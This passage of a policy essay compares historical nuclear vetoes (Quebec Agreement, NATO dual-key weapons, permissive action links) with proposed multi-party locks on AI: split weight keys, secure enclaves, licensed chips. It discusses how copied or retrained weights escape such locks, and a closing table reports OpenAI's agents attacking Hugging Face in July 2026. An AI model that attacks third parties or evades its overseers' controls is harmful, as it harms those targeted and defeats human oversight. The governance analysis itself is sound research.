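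The agreement would also have to define carefully what the veto covered. The MP Tony Benn told the Commons that by 1954 the White House and Truman were both saying the Quebec Agreement had never applied to the hydrogen bomb (Hansard, 1954). A veto over one AI model could become worthless just as quickly if it didn't extend to the model's successors.

### Congress against the ally

Vandenberg and Hickenlooper reasonably complained that a president had secretly given a foreign government a say over the country's most important weapon, and that Congress had found out by chance, two years after the war. But they removed the British veto without getting one for Congress. From January 1948 the president could decide to use the bomb without anyone else's consent, and Truman's briefing paper for Attlee's visit said that by law only the president could authorise its use.

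The senators weren't solely responsible for ending the clause, since the State Department wanted it gone too, but they threatened British aid and created the urgency. Proposals that give vetoes to both Congress and allied states are likely to produce the same rivalry, since a senator may see a Japanese veto over American AI as an insult to the Senate. One remedy might be to create both vetoes in the same law, so that senators who attacked the allies' veto would put their own at risk.

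### Uranium and Marshall aid

An ally can lose its veto even while it supplies something the stronger country needs. Britain's scientists mattered less to the United States once the bomb worked, but in 1947 Britain still had uranium that the Americans urgently wanted. It lost the veto anyway because it needed American aid even more than the Americans needed its ore.

Britain also seems to have valued the veto less than technical information. In Arneson's summary of Attlee's 1946 telegrams to Truman, Attlee complains about the lack of help with British plants and doesn't mention the consent clause. The Netherlands or Japan could make a similar choice about AI. Their chipmaking equipment gives them leverage, but they might use it to get access to the best models or continued military protection, and give up the veto.

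Allies could protect themselves better by supplying equipment and spare parts only as long as the United States kept the veto in place. Britain had no such arrangement in 1947, when it bargained over the uranium and the veto together and gave up both. The arrangement would still rely on the Americans to respect a legal commitment, but an ally could stop deliveries without their help, which would give it leverage at least while the United States still needed more chips.

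### Did the veto simply serve its purpose?

A more favourable reading is that the veto lasted as long as the bargain behind it. The agreement's preamble refers to safety in "the present War", and Arneson describes its sole object as completing the bomb during that war. The United States obtained British consent before its only two atomic attacks. It later pressed Britain to agree to end the clause, but did not break a promise. On this reading, the United States respected a weaker ally's veto over the most powerful weapon in the world for more than four years.

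Nobody broke the consent clause, but it ended even though it had no expiry date and Roosevelt and Churchill had planned for cooperation to outlast the war. It was also never seriously tested, because Britain never refused consent and no president tried to use the bomb after Nagasaki while the clause was in force. The history therefore doesn't show whether an American president would obey a refusal, which is what would matter most to an ally with a vote over superintelligence.

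Britain responded to American secrecy by building its own bomb. It secretly decided to do so in January 1947, a year before it lost the veto, so the end of technical cooperation probably mattered more than losing the veto. In 1954 Churchill told the Commons that British work had "obtained an independent position" (Hansard, 1954). An ally shut out of American AI may also want to build its own, though it would struggle to match frontier models without a comparable supply of chips.

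By then Britain also had new leverage, because American bombers were using its airfields. Blackburn had argued in 1951 that a country that would be among the first targets in a war deserved a say in whether to start one. The United States later accepted that using those bases in an emergency would be a joint decision.

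## Whether a physical lock works better, judged by NATO's dual-key weapons

The Quebec Agreement gave Britain only a legal veto over American use of nuclear weapons, which Britain gave up in 1948. NATO later adopted dual-key weapons, which can be used only if two governments each act. By 1959, British officers held a physical key to nuclear missiles based in Britain.

The change followed the Soviet launch of the first satellite in October 1957. Soviet rockets would soon be able to reach American cities, and European governments wondered whether the United States would still risk a nuclear war to defend Europe. At a summit in Paris that December, NATO's leaders agreed to store American warheads in Europe for allied forces to use if war came. American law forbade foreign governments to possess American nuclear weapons, so the ally owned the aircraft or missile and the United States kept custody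 of the warhead until the president released it.

### How the two keys worked

Britain received 60 Thor missiles under a February 1958 agreement, and the Royal Air Force operated them from 20 sites in eastern England. A Thor could reach Moscow with a warhead nearly 100 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A British officer turned one key to start the countdown, and an American officer turned another to arm the warhead. Italy received 30 similar missiles, called Jupiters, and Turkey received 15.

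With slower weapons, the Americans could keep more than a key. They normally stored the warheads of Honest John battlefield rockets in a guarded bunker. If they had to fit a warhead to its rocket during a crisis, they kept the arming plug, a small part the warhead needed to explode. For the Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile, they kept the arming plug and the motor igniters, and also controlled the firing console. But Thor and Jupiter missiles carried complete warheads, because removing a part and putting it back would have delayed the launch too much. The history by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) describes American custody of such missiles as hanging "by the thin thread" of one key.

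Even so, this was much firmer than the Quebec Agreement. Neither government could launch a Thor by the normal procedure if the other's officer refused. The main weakness was that the host country's troops might bypass that procedure, since they greatly outnumbered the few Americans at each site.

### Holifield's tour of the bases

In November and December 1960 Chet Holifield, a Democratic congressman from California, led four other members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on a tour of 15 nuclear installations in 8 countries, from Britain to Turkey. In an early 1961 briefing paper, the US State Department summarised what they reported and called the system of American custody "fictional". Holifield used the same word in his letter to President Kennedy for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961).

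The alert aircraft alarmed the visitors most. NATO's supreme commander, the American general Lauris Norstad, had ordered allied squadrons to keep some fighter-bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, with American bombs already attached. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who went on the tour, later recalled a group of these aircraft guarded by one young American soldier with a rifle. If the allied pilots had decided to take off without permission, the soldier could have done little except shoot at them.

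In 1958 the Defense Department had told Congress that a bomb's nuclear parts would stay separate from the aircraft. Norstad gave his order in January 1960, but the committee learned of it only after the alert had begun in July. Each squadron kept two aircraft ready at first, and usually four by May 1962.

Holifield's subcommittee also thought that saboteurs could easily damage the Italian Jupiters, and it opposed building the Turkish sites at all. Turkey's army had overthrown its government in May 1960, so the wrong people could plausibly take over an allied base. The subcommittee suggested offering missiles on Polaris submarines to NATO instead.

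### The same words for a weaker key

None of this required anyone to rewrite an agreement. According to the US State Department's *State Department Role in Atomic Weapon Stockpile Custodial Arrangements*, a February 1961 paper, a typical agreement with an ally said that custody "will be the responsibility of the United States" and that American personnel would be present for that purpose. It did not say what they would do, so its terms covered both an American guarding a locked bunker and one standing beside an armed German aircraft.

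The word "custody" helped. The Atomic Energy Act used "possession" instead, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles seems to have introduced "custody" at the Paris summit. NATO's military headquarters then defined it as enough control over a weapon that anyone else would need "an act of force" to get it, but did not specify how much force.

The diplomats who negotiated the agreements didn't know how soldiers were applying them. The State Department sent a man to look at typical sites in the summer of 1960, but he got no further than Paris because Norstad objected to the inspection. The Pentagon first sent the department the detailed arrangements on 30 January 1961, after the department had already assured the Soviet Union that the United States kept "exclusive custody" of these weapons. The department warned in its paper that the armed forces would keep pressing for refinements to improve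 readiness, and that nobody could judge an arrangement for a fully assembled weapon without going to see it.

This pressure shaped the 1959 plans for Britain's air defences. Britain was developing the Lightning, a fighter meant to intercept Soviet bombers, and American officials wanted to arm it with the Genie, an air-to-air rocket with a nuclear warhead. Because an interceptor may have only a few minutes to reach a bomber, in June the US Department of Defense (1959) proposed "control without physical custody". Americans would watch over the loaded aircraft on the ground, but after takeoff only the British pilot would have physical custody of the weapon. A senior American commander would first have to confirm the British declaration of an alert, and later confirm that the target was hostile.

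That October, Secretary of State Christian Herter and the secretary of defense put the idea to President Eisenhower in a memorandum, *Request for Authority to Provide Atomic Weapons for U.K. Air Defense Forces* (1959). They explained that Americans could keep full custody of the warheads for Britain's missiles and bombers until the president released them, but that an interceptor could not wait for his decision. They asked him to authorise the use of the rockets in advance, under the agreed conditions. American control over the rockets would then have depended on a radio message instead of a guard and an arming plug.

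The Joint Committee objected. Holifield told a hearing in February 1960 that an American guard might amount to custody while the aircraft stood on the runway, but not "after the wheels are up". The committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, thought the United States lost exclusive custody as soon as the weapon was attached, and he wanted Congress to decide openly whether to allow joint possession. The administration resisted changing the law because it feared losing freedom of action. The Genie plan stalled and ran out of money that summer.

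The committee could block the Genie plan because the administration had told it beforehand, but it couldn't block the alert aircraft, which it discovered when they were already on the runways. A keyholder that only reads the agreement may not notice that its key is no longer needed. If allies held parts of an AI model's encrypted weights, for example, they would need regular access to the data centres to check that nobody was keeping a decrypted copy ready for emergencies.

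### The lock inside the bomb

Holifield's subcommittee recommended putting a lock on every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. The device became known as a permissive action link (PAL), and it prevents anyone from arming the weapon without a code from higher authority. Intruders who overpower the soldier guarding a bomb would still need the code to arm it.

In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the available locks in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs would get an electro-mechanical lock that needed a preset number. As a stopgap, some older bombs would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. No suitable lock was ready for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon.

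Wiesner thought these locks would probably stop a deranged individual, and would deter American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders during a crisis or a battle. But they couldn't guarantee that a weapon would stay unusable after an organised group or a foreign government seized it. Thieves with enough time and skill might bypass the lock, and preventing that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when they tried. Wiesner left the legal and political requirements of American control out of his review.

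He gave Kennedy five options. The cheapest would cost $2.9 million and cover the Jupiters and the allied aircraft on alert. The widest would cost about $23 million, take until August 1964, and cover all the weapons meant for allied forces as well as the American forces' own weapons assigned to NATO, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. Kennedy chose the widest option on 6 June 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, which meant the locks would restrain American officers as well as allied ones.

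How strictly a PAL controls a weapon depends on who is allowed to hold the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it, and that in an emergency headquarters could release it to the American custodian beside the weapon. That would restore the same readiness and risk as before. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that the US Air Force had kept the codes on its US-based Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 to avoid slowing a launch. The Air Force has disputed this.

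The lock also doesn't restrain whoever legitimately controls the code. It protected the president's decision from everyone below him, while people who fear a presidential coup want almost the opposite from a key. Engineers could in principle divide a code between two authorities, but Kennedy didn't ask for that.

PALs have nevertheless lasted better than the guards' custody did, and Wiesner's memorandum suggests why. Fitting a separate warhead or a missing plug took time, so every officer who wanted a faster launch had a reason to get rid of that step. Officers had much less reason to remove a PAL, which added almost no delay because troops already had to wait for an order to fire and the code could be sent with it.

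### What an allied key could stop

The locks strengthened the American veto over allied use, but no ally got a lock on America's own weapons in return. An ally could refuse to turn its key at a Thor missile site or to let its pilots take off, which gave it control only over its own forces.

Britain also had a say over American bombers on its territory. Under an understanding from the early 1950s, the two governments would decide jointly whether to use the bases in an emergency, "in the light of the circumstances at the time". In June 1958 the diplomats Robert Murphy and Patrick Dean worked out the procedure in the US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), usually called the Murphy-Dean agreement. The president and the prime minister would speak personally and decide together. The procedure covered the Thors, British bombers with nuclear weapons and the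 units of America's Strategic Air Command in Britain. If an attack was already under way, the American commander could send his alert bombers towards their targets before the two leaders had agreed, but the bombers could not pass a set line without further orders.

The agreement did not cover American nuclear forces outside Britain. The United States could also move its aircraft from Britain to other bases, where it would no longer need British consent to use them.

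| Decision | Could Washington stop it? | Could the ally stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Using an allied missile or aircraft with an American warhead | Yes, with a key or code | Yes, by keeping its own crew from acting |
| Attacking with American bombers from British bases | Yes | Yes, under the agreement with Britain |
| Attacking with American forces based elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Taking the American warheads home | Yes | No |

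The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed the limits of Turkey's key. Turkey owned its Jupiter missiles and was supposed to share in any decision to fire them. But Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he would remove them if the Soviet missiles left Cuba, and he didn't ask the Turkish government first. The Jupiters were gone by the following spring, and American submarines with Polaris missiles took over their targets.

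### France, the missile fleet and the planning group

France rejected the bargain. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on nuclear sharing in 1960 records that France would not accept American nuclear weapons for any forces on its soil unless it had primary control of them. France tested its own bomb in February of that year and has kept an independent nuclear force ever since.

French leaders had recognized that a dual key lets a reluctant partner block an attack but can't make that partner join one. Herter told colleagues in November 1960 that the allies' main fear was that the United States would stay out if the Soviet Union attacked only Europe. An American key on every European weapon confirmed that the United States could stay out.

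The US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 467th Meeting of the National Security Council* describes the Eisenhower administration's plan to assign five Polaris submarines to NATO by 1963 but keep them under American control. If the allies then bought another 100 missiles and put them under NATO control, the American submarines would come under NATO control too. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates doubted that Congress would ever agree to that.

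Under Kennedy this became the Multilateral Force, a proposed fleet of 25 surface ships with 200 Polaris missiles. Each ship would have a crew from several countries, so that no government could take one for itself. West Germany was keen, but France was hostile and Britain reluctant. The allies would have paid for the fleet, while the United States would have kept its veto over firing. President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing for it in December 1964, and the project ended. Allies might object to MacAskill's AI project for a similar reason, since it would ask them to invest while the United States kept 52% of it.

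NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group in 1966. Defence ministers from every member except France use it to discuss nuclear plans and policy. NATO says that a nuclear mission needs the group's explicit political approval as well as authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. The group works by consensus, but its members can't veto every American strike, because the president can order one outside NATO without asking them. Since 1962 the allies have also accepted that they will be consulted only if time and circumstances permit.

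Nuclear sharing continues. Recent independent estimates put about 100 American B61 bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. The United States controls the codes, and allied pilots would fly most of the missions. In 2025 Britain announced that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join the arrangement. Nobody has used a dual-key weapon in war, so there is no evidence of what would happen if one government turned its key and the other refused.

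### Britain refuses its bases in 2026

The understanding on British bases was tested in February 2026, though with conventional weapons. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, refused Donald Trump's request to use Diego Garcia, an island base in the Indian Ocean, and Fairford, in Gloucestershire, for strikes on Iran. Starmer told him that a pre-emptive attack from the bases would breach international law, according to Business Standard's *British PM refuses to let US use Diego Garcia base*, which cites The Times. Trump reportedly retaliated by withdrawing his support for a British treaty on the islands around Diego Garcia.

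The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February without using the British bases. Iran responded by firing at several Gulf states, and on 1 March Starmer agreed to a narrower American request, as The Business Times' *Starmer grants US limited use of UK bases in shift of stance* (2026) reported. American aircraft could use the bases to destroy missiles that threatened Britain's partners in the region. The UK government's *Prime Minister's oral statement on Iran* (2026) described the permission as "strictly limited to agreed defensive purposes". Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, kept the limited permission in July, according to i24NEWS's *Burnham approves use of UK bases for some US strikes on Iran* (2026).

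This is better evidence than the Quebec Agreement, because here Britain refused. Trump was angry, but he launched the opening attack without the bases. The refusal did not prevent the war, though it probably made the operation less convenient, since Fairford is the only airfield in Europe designed for America's heavy bombers.

Britain had more trouble enforcing its conditions once it had agreed to let American forces use its bases. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubts that anyone could reliably tell which Iranian missile sites threatened the Gulf states and which threatened Israel or American troops. Britain's terms also made a difficult demand of American pilots, who were supposed to leave alone missiles aimed only at other American troops. Drone Wars UK's *Use of Fairford for Strikes against Iran* (2026), a campaign group's briefing,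 likewise argues that Britain would struggle to keep American missions within the limits.

Parliament learned little about how the government checked. In February an MP asked what law made American use of the bases a joint decision. The defence minister Al Carns named no law in his written answer and said Britain considers each request case by case (Carns (2026), in *USA*). In May Carns was asked whether ministers review the targets before approving a mission. He restated the terms of the permission and said the government considers the legal basis for any support it gives. The UK Parliament's *United States Military and Security Operations (Oversight) Bill*, which a backbencher introduced, would have Parliament's intelligence committee oversee American operations from the bases.

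An ally that hosted data centres for an American AI project could be in the same position. It could refuse to let the model run on its soil, and an American president might well respect that. But if he could run the same model in Virginia, the refusal would keep the ally out of the operation without stopping it.

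## Whether AI systems can be locked to several keyholders

Engineers can lock an AI model's weights file or the computer that runs the model, though a model has no casing to hold a built-in lock like a bomb's permissive action link. Locking the file gives keyholders quite different powers from locking the computer.

### Splitting the key to the weights

A developer can encrypt a model's weights, which makes the file useless to anyone without the key. The key is a long number. Since 1979, cryptographers have had a method, called secret sharing, for dividing a number among several people so that some minimum of them must cooperate to recover it.

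Suppose the secret is 7 and three countries will each hold a share, with any two shares enough to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks another number at random, say 3, and uses the line 7 + 3*x*. At *x* = 1, 2 and 3, the line gives 10, 13 and 16. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so each share is the remainder after dividing by 11, and the three countries receive 10, 2 and 5.

Two points fix a line, so any two countries can find the secret. Between the first two countries' points, the value changes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 therefore gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

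One country can't learn anything about the secret from its share alone. The first country knows that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1, but it doesn't know the slope. If the slope were 10, the secret would be 0, if it were 9, the secret would be 1, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was random. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the share contains no information about the secret.

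Requiring more than two countries to agree takes a curve instead of a line. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) states the general rule that recovering a polynomial of degree *t* takes *t* + 1 shares. MacAskill's rule that six of nine founders must agree would need a polynomial of degree five. Each founder could store the whole encrypted model and one share of the key, and the project could lose three shares and still be able to decrypt the model.

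This protects the weights only if nobody has kept the whole key or an unencrypted copy. Ordinary training leaves the finished weights readable on somebody's computers, so the founders would have to supervise the end of the training run as well as the vault.

### Weights have to be readable to run

To run a model, a computer normally needs the model's weights unencrypted in its memory. Once six founders have combined their shares of the key to decrypt the weights, whoever controls the data centre that holds them can keep using them without asking again. A split key therefore protects stored weights much better than a running system. It would suit a dangerous model that governments keep in reserve, but if the model were in daily use, the founders would give up most of their control as soon as they first decrypted it.

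Multi-party computation can run a model while its weights stay split among several parties. Each party computes on its own shares, and the parties combine only the final answer. If every party's share were necessary, any of them could stop the model partway through an answer. But the method is extremely slow. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the first test on a model with 7 billion weights took about five minutes per token, so an answer of 200 tokens would take almost 17 hours. Frontier models can be more than a hundred times larger. The test also assumed that all three parties followed the agreed steps. Even with small networks on a laptop, *Federated Inference* (2026) reports a slowdown of roughly 50 to 200 times, not counting delays from sending messages between the parties.

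*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise with less overhead. Each participant runs only part of the model, so nobody has all of it. About every 30 seconds, the system transforms the parts so that those taken at different times don't fit together. The transformation adds 3% to the time an answer takes. These figures come from the company Pluralis Research, which is developing the method for community projects, not governments. If each founding state ran one part, any of them could presumably stop the model by switching off its own computers, provided nobody else had a copy of its part. But every token would have to travel between the countries, and the 3% doesn't include that delay.

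### Computers that run only approved jobs

A more practical approach is to make the weights readable only inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that the data centre's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer put into it. Keyholders could check that fingerprint and release their shares only to a program they had all approved. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which this protection reduces speed by less than 7%.

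Two organisations first tried jointly approving a job this way in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, report a pilot by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the real secrets. The process took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing. People spent the rest on a call, writing, reading and approving the code.

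In August 2026, Google announced a trial with real secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The tests ran in an enclave that ran code only after both sides had approved it.

The guarantee assumes that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In this trial Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and ran the service that checked the fingerprint, so the evaluators had to trust it more than the design ideally requires. Some of Google's code was too difficult to replace with open code, and AVERI agreed to go ahead although it couldn't inspect all of it. The trial used a single chip, while the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues acknowledge all of this and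 plan to try larger clusters next.

The more important limit for shared control is that the evaluators' key covered only the test. Google kept other copies of the model and could run them without anyone's approval. The side that hosts the enclave can also switch it off at any time, while the other side can't.

Joint approval would be most useful for AI systems with a narrow job. If the Justice Department's search for suspects ran in an enclave, a committee of Congress could approve a program that looks only for large frauds, and the department couldn't use it to look for protesters without the committee's further approval. But if the committee approved a general assistant that follows any instruction an official types, its approval would cover nearly every use.

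Keyholders could also make approval expire. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a demonstration built for the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The model runs in an enclave that checks with a custodian's server before each answer. The borrower gets a fixed number of queries, and the model stops answering if the custodian turns off the server. The demonstration had one custodian, but engineers could in principle require several.

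### Chips that need a licence

Keyholders could control the chips instead of the model. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of tiny circuits into each AI chip. Ten thousand would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Each circuit holds an allowance that starts at zero, rises when the owner obtains a licence with a valid digital signature, and falls with every operation. When the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks some function that the chip needs. The chip would therefore stop without a shutdown signal, even if the keyholders couldn't find it. Each licence could require signatures from several independent bodies.

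Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down legitimate users. But a refusal to renew then also takes days to have any effect. GPT-6.2 Astra finished the British institute's hacking test within hours, so keyholders who noticed an attack under way would probably be too late to stop it.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a lock that could allow some uses of a chip and block others. They would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with another processor that monitors everything going in and out. The chip's owner or a quorum of states could set the rules. For instance, a large training run might need the approval of several governments, while smaller jobs could go ahead without it. The box could also encrypt a new model's weights as soon as the model was created, so that only approved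 machines could use them. But it couldn't distinguish between people looking for software flaws to repair and people looking for flaws to exploit.

The choice of who must sign matters as much as the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers giving each bloc of states the power to disable much of the others' AI computing. It expects blocs to use this power mainly as leverage to make a leading state slow down or share its technology. Alternatively, chips could run with a licence from any one of several major states, so they would stop only if all of those states refused. Letting each bloc disable the others' computing gives allies more protection against a dominant United States, but it also lets one angry government shut down computing that its neighbours' hospitals rely on. Exempting small clusters and work that the states had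 already approved would reduce that danger.

The same report says automatic enforcement may not always be best. If one state secretly freed its chips from the rules, the others might need time to unlock their own. A cheating state would gain less under an agreement enforced only by mutual inspection, because the others could abandon the agreement as soon as they caught it.

No licensed chip of this kind exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls enforcement inside the hardware "largely theoretical" and describes remote disablement as politically speculative, because governments guard their sovereignty. New chips take years to design, and replacing the old ones takes longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a separate processor beside an ordinary chip as more realistic in the near term than redesigning the chip itself.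 Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to depend heavily on padlocks, seals and cameras. An ally that wanted a key in the next few years would therefore rely more on physical security, like NATO's guards, than on a lock built into the hardware, like the one inside the bomb.

### Data centres in several countries

A government can cut the power to a data centre on its own soil without new technology. A record-breaking training run might need every site, which would let each host veto it. But the American half of the computers in MacAskill's proposal would almost certainly be enough to run the finished model, and the shutdown switches he proposes would work abroad only if the host country left them connected. No group of governments has tried either arrangement with a frontier model.

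The locks differ most in what happens when a keyholder changes its mind. The table assumes that the keyholder's consent is necessary.

| Lock | If the keyholder refuses at the start | If it withdraws consent later |
|---|---|---|
| Split key to stored weights | The weights stay encrypted | The model keeps running |
| Multi-party computation | The model can't run | It stops at once |
| Enclave with joint approval | The job doesn't run | Only the host can stop it, unless approval expires |
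| Licensed chips | The chips stay off | They stop when the licence runs out |
| Data centre on the keyholder's soil | That site stays off | That site stops and the others continue |

### How an AI model differs from a warhead

The biggest obstacle to putting AI under a shared lock is that model weights can be copied. A government can discover that a warhead is missing by counting its stockpile, but copying weights leaves the original in place, and a lock on the original does not restrict the copy. Keyholders would therefore have to lock every copy from the end of training onwards, whereas a permissive action link (PAL) has to protect only the bomb it is in.

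Retraining also makes shared locks less effective for AI than for nuclear weapons. Anyone with a usable copy of a model can train it to follow someone else's orders, but an officer guarding a warhead can't quickly turn it into a different weapon. An enclave could help, since Trask and colleagues speculate that it would halt if the weights no longer matched the approved fingerprint. But it couldn't stop another developer from training a comparable model from scratch. A rival AI company may already have the chips it needs, whereas a country that wants its own bomb has to obtain uranium or plutonium.

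Shared locks mostly benefit from AI being used continuously, because keyholders can change their minds while the system is in use. Nobody can withdraw consent after a warhead explodes, but a president using AI to watch the opposition would need the system to run for months, so keyholders who had approved it by mistake could let its licence lapse. A split key doesn't allow this because the keyholders use it only once.

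AI's dependence on large computing sites also favours shared locks, especially for training. Unlike a warhead, which fits in a lorry, a frontier training run needs a data centre that inspectors can find and a host government can switch off. Running one copy takes far less hardware: a model with a trillion one-byte weights would fit in the memory of 13 H100 chips, which would fit in a small room. But a government that wanted AI to replace a ministry or an army would need to run a great many copies at once, which would again require large sites. Shared locks therefore look most promising for starting big training runs and for large-scale government use, and least promising for a single copy that has already escaped.

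## Which decisions are too fast to share

A decision that needs several keyholders takes longer than one person's order. In an emergency, defenders of a single chain of command argue, the country may not have that time. Their argument runs:

1. Some threats leave only minutes to respond.
2. Getting another keyholder's consent takes longer than that.
3. The delay would do more harm than a leader who abused the power to act alone.
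4. So one person must be able to decide alone.

All three premises have to hold for the same decision, and for most decisions about AI, at least one fails. Congress could spend a month considering the Justice Department's system for finding suspects without exposing anyone to a sudden attack. Consent can also be quick. When South Korea's president declared martial law late on 3 December 2024, 190 members of parliament reached the chamber and voted to end it about two and a half hours later. Some abuses, such as retraining an automated army to obey one man, would do more harm than almost any delay.

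Very short deadlines also undermine the conclusion. If a network has two seconds to block an intruder, the president can't decide in time either. A program has to respond, using rules written earlier, and there is usually time to share the work of writing them.

### Ten minutes to answer a missile attack

The argument is strongest for nuclear retaliation. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, and he needs nobody's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that time. Detecting the attack and sending the order take up part of that time, so the president might have less than ten minutes to choose. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, put the time at six minutes or less in some situations, after a briefing as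 short as 30 seconds.

Consulting a second keyholder could easily use up those minutes. But the deadline comes partly from the choice of weapons. Russia knows where the American missile silos are, so a president who waits may lose the missiles in them. Submarines at sea would probably survive and could wait months for an order. Blair therefore wanted to scrap the silo missiles and stop launching on warning alone. He also thought haste was dangerous because a president might launch an attack in response to a false alarm.

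Others would keep the silo missiles but take them off alert. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, raised two objections to this in *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025). The missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after maintenance, and in a crisis Russia and the United States might race to get their missiles ready first. AI developers have an easier way to gain time. If a company can automatically cut its agents off from the internet, everyone has longer to decide what to do next.

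### First use is slower

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between the military waking the president, because missiles are coming, and the president waking the military, because he wants to attack. When the president wakes the military, he may have hours or days. Blair estimates that even bombers on full alert would need about eight hours to get near their targets. But the launch procedure is much the same in both cases, so a president can start a nuclear war using a procedure that planners made fast for responding to an attack.

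In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) proposed extra checks only on the first use of nuclear weapons. The defence secretary would certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy, and the rule would not apply during an enemy attack. They argue that these checks would protect the president's authority as well as limit it. At present, officers might refuse an order that seemed irrational but have no clear legal basis for refusing. Two certificates would reassure them that the order was genuine and lawful, and a missing one would give them a legal reason to refuse. Hackers would also find it harder to forge an order.

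Bills in Congress range from giving it a veto to only requiring that it be notified. A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Ted Lieu, who also co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, would forbid the first use of nuclear weapons unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised their use. A bill by Representative Scott Peters would make the defence secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. Another would only make the secretary notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if war had not been declared. Blair worried that the Markey-Lieu rule might take too long if North Korea were about to launch. He added that once Congress had consented, the president could still make a terrible decision later in the same crisis.

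The main reply is that nuclear weapons deter attacks only if enemies believe the president can use them. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, argues that requiring an extra approval would cause delay and doubt, which an enemy might exploit. She would rather have defence and legal officials discuss war plans with Congress in peacetime, and have Congress fund new weapons only if these discussions take place.

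Delay is the weaker of the two objections. Betts and Waxman's proposal exempts retaliation, and two phone calls would add little time to a decision that takes days. Doubt about whether the United States would use nuclear weapons first is a more serious problem, because it threatens to do so partly to protect its allies from invasion. An invader might gamble that the attorney general would refuse to sign. But an invader can already gamble that a president won't risk American cities for a foreign one. A second signature would make that gamble somewhat more attractive, which seems acceptable in exchange for a check on an unprovoked nuclear war.

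Knight-Boyle raises more practical objections. Lawyers could argue about whether an enemy attack had begun. The president appoints the defence secretary, who may therefore be a poor check on him. An official whose approval is required might be dead or out of reach. Blair reported that in exercises and real missile alerts, sometimes none of the president's advisers joined the emergency call in time.

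Naming substitutes would help when officials can't be reached. If each official has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes, a single required keyholder would fail to answer in time 10% of the time. If any one of three could approve, all three would fail to answer only 0.1% of the time, assuming that one attack doesn't kill them all. But substitutes also weaken the check. If each of the three independently had a 20% chance of approving an abusive order, a president who could ask them in turn would find a willing one about 49% of the time.

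The American missile force already accepts this trade. According to Knight-Boyle, five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews can launch them even if the other six officers refuse. That arrangement may suit defence against a foreign attack, but it would be a bad way to authorise AI surveillance of a country's own citizens.

### How much time AI decisions allow

Few decisions about AI have to be made as quickly as a response to a missile attack. The table gives rough estimates of how long each decision can take, based on events in 2026 where there are any.

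| Decision | Time available | Evidence from 2026 | Room for a second or third keyholder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an automated cyberattack | Perhaps seconds | None; this is an assumption about fast attacks | Only in writing the rules beforehand |
| Stopping AI agents that are attacking someone | Hours to days | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July | Yes for restarting them, but one person should be able to stop them |
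| Taking a public model offline | Days | The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its release | Yes, a judge |
| Releasing a new model | Weeks | The June executive order allows up to 30 days of early government access | Yes, two or three |
| Resuming training after an incident | Weeks | OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks | Yes, two or three |
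| Letting AI choose suspects, or changing whom an automated army obeys | Months | No event imposed a deadline | Yes, including Congress |

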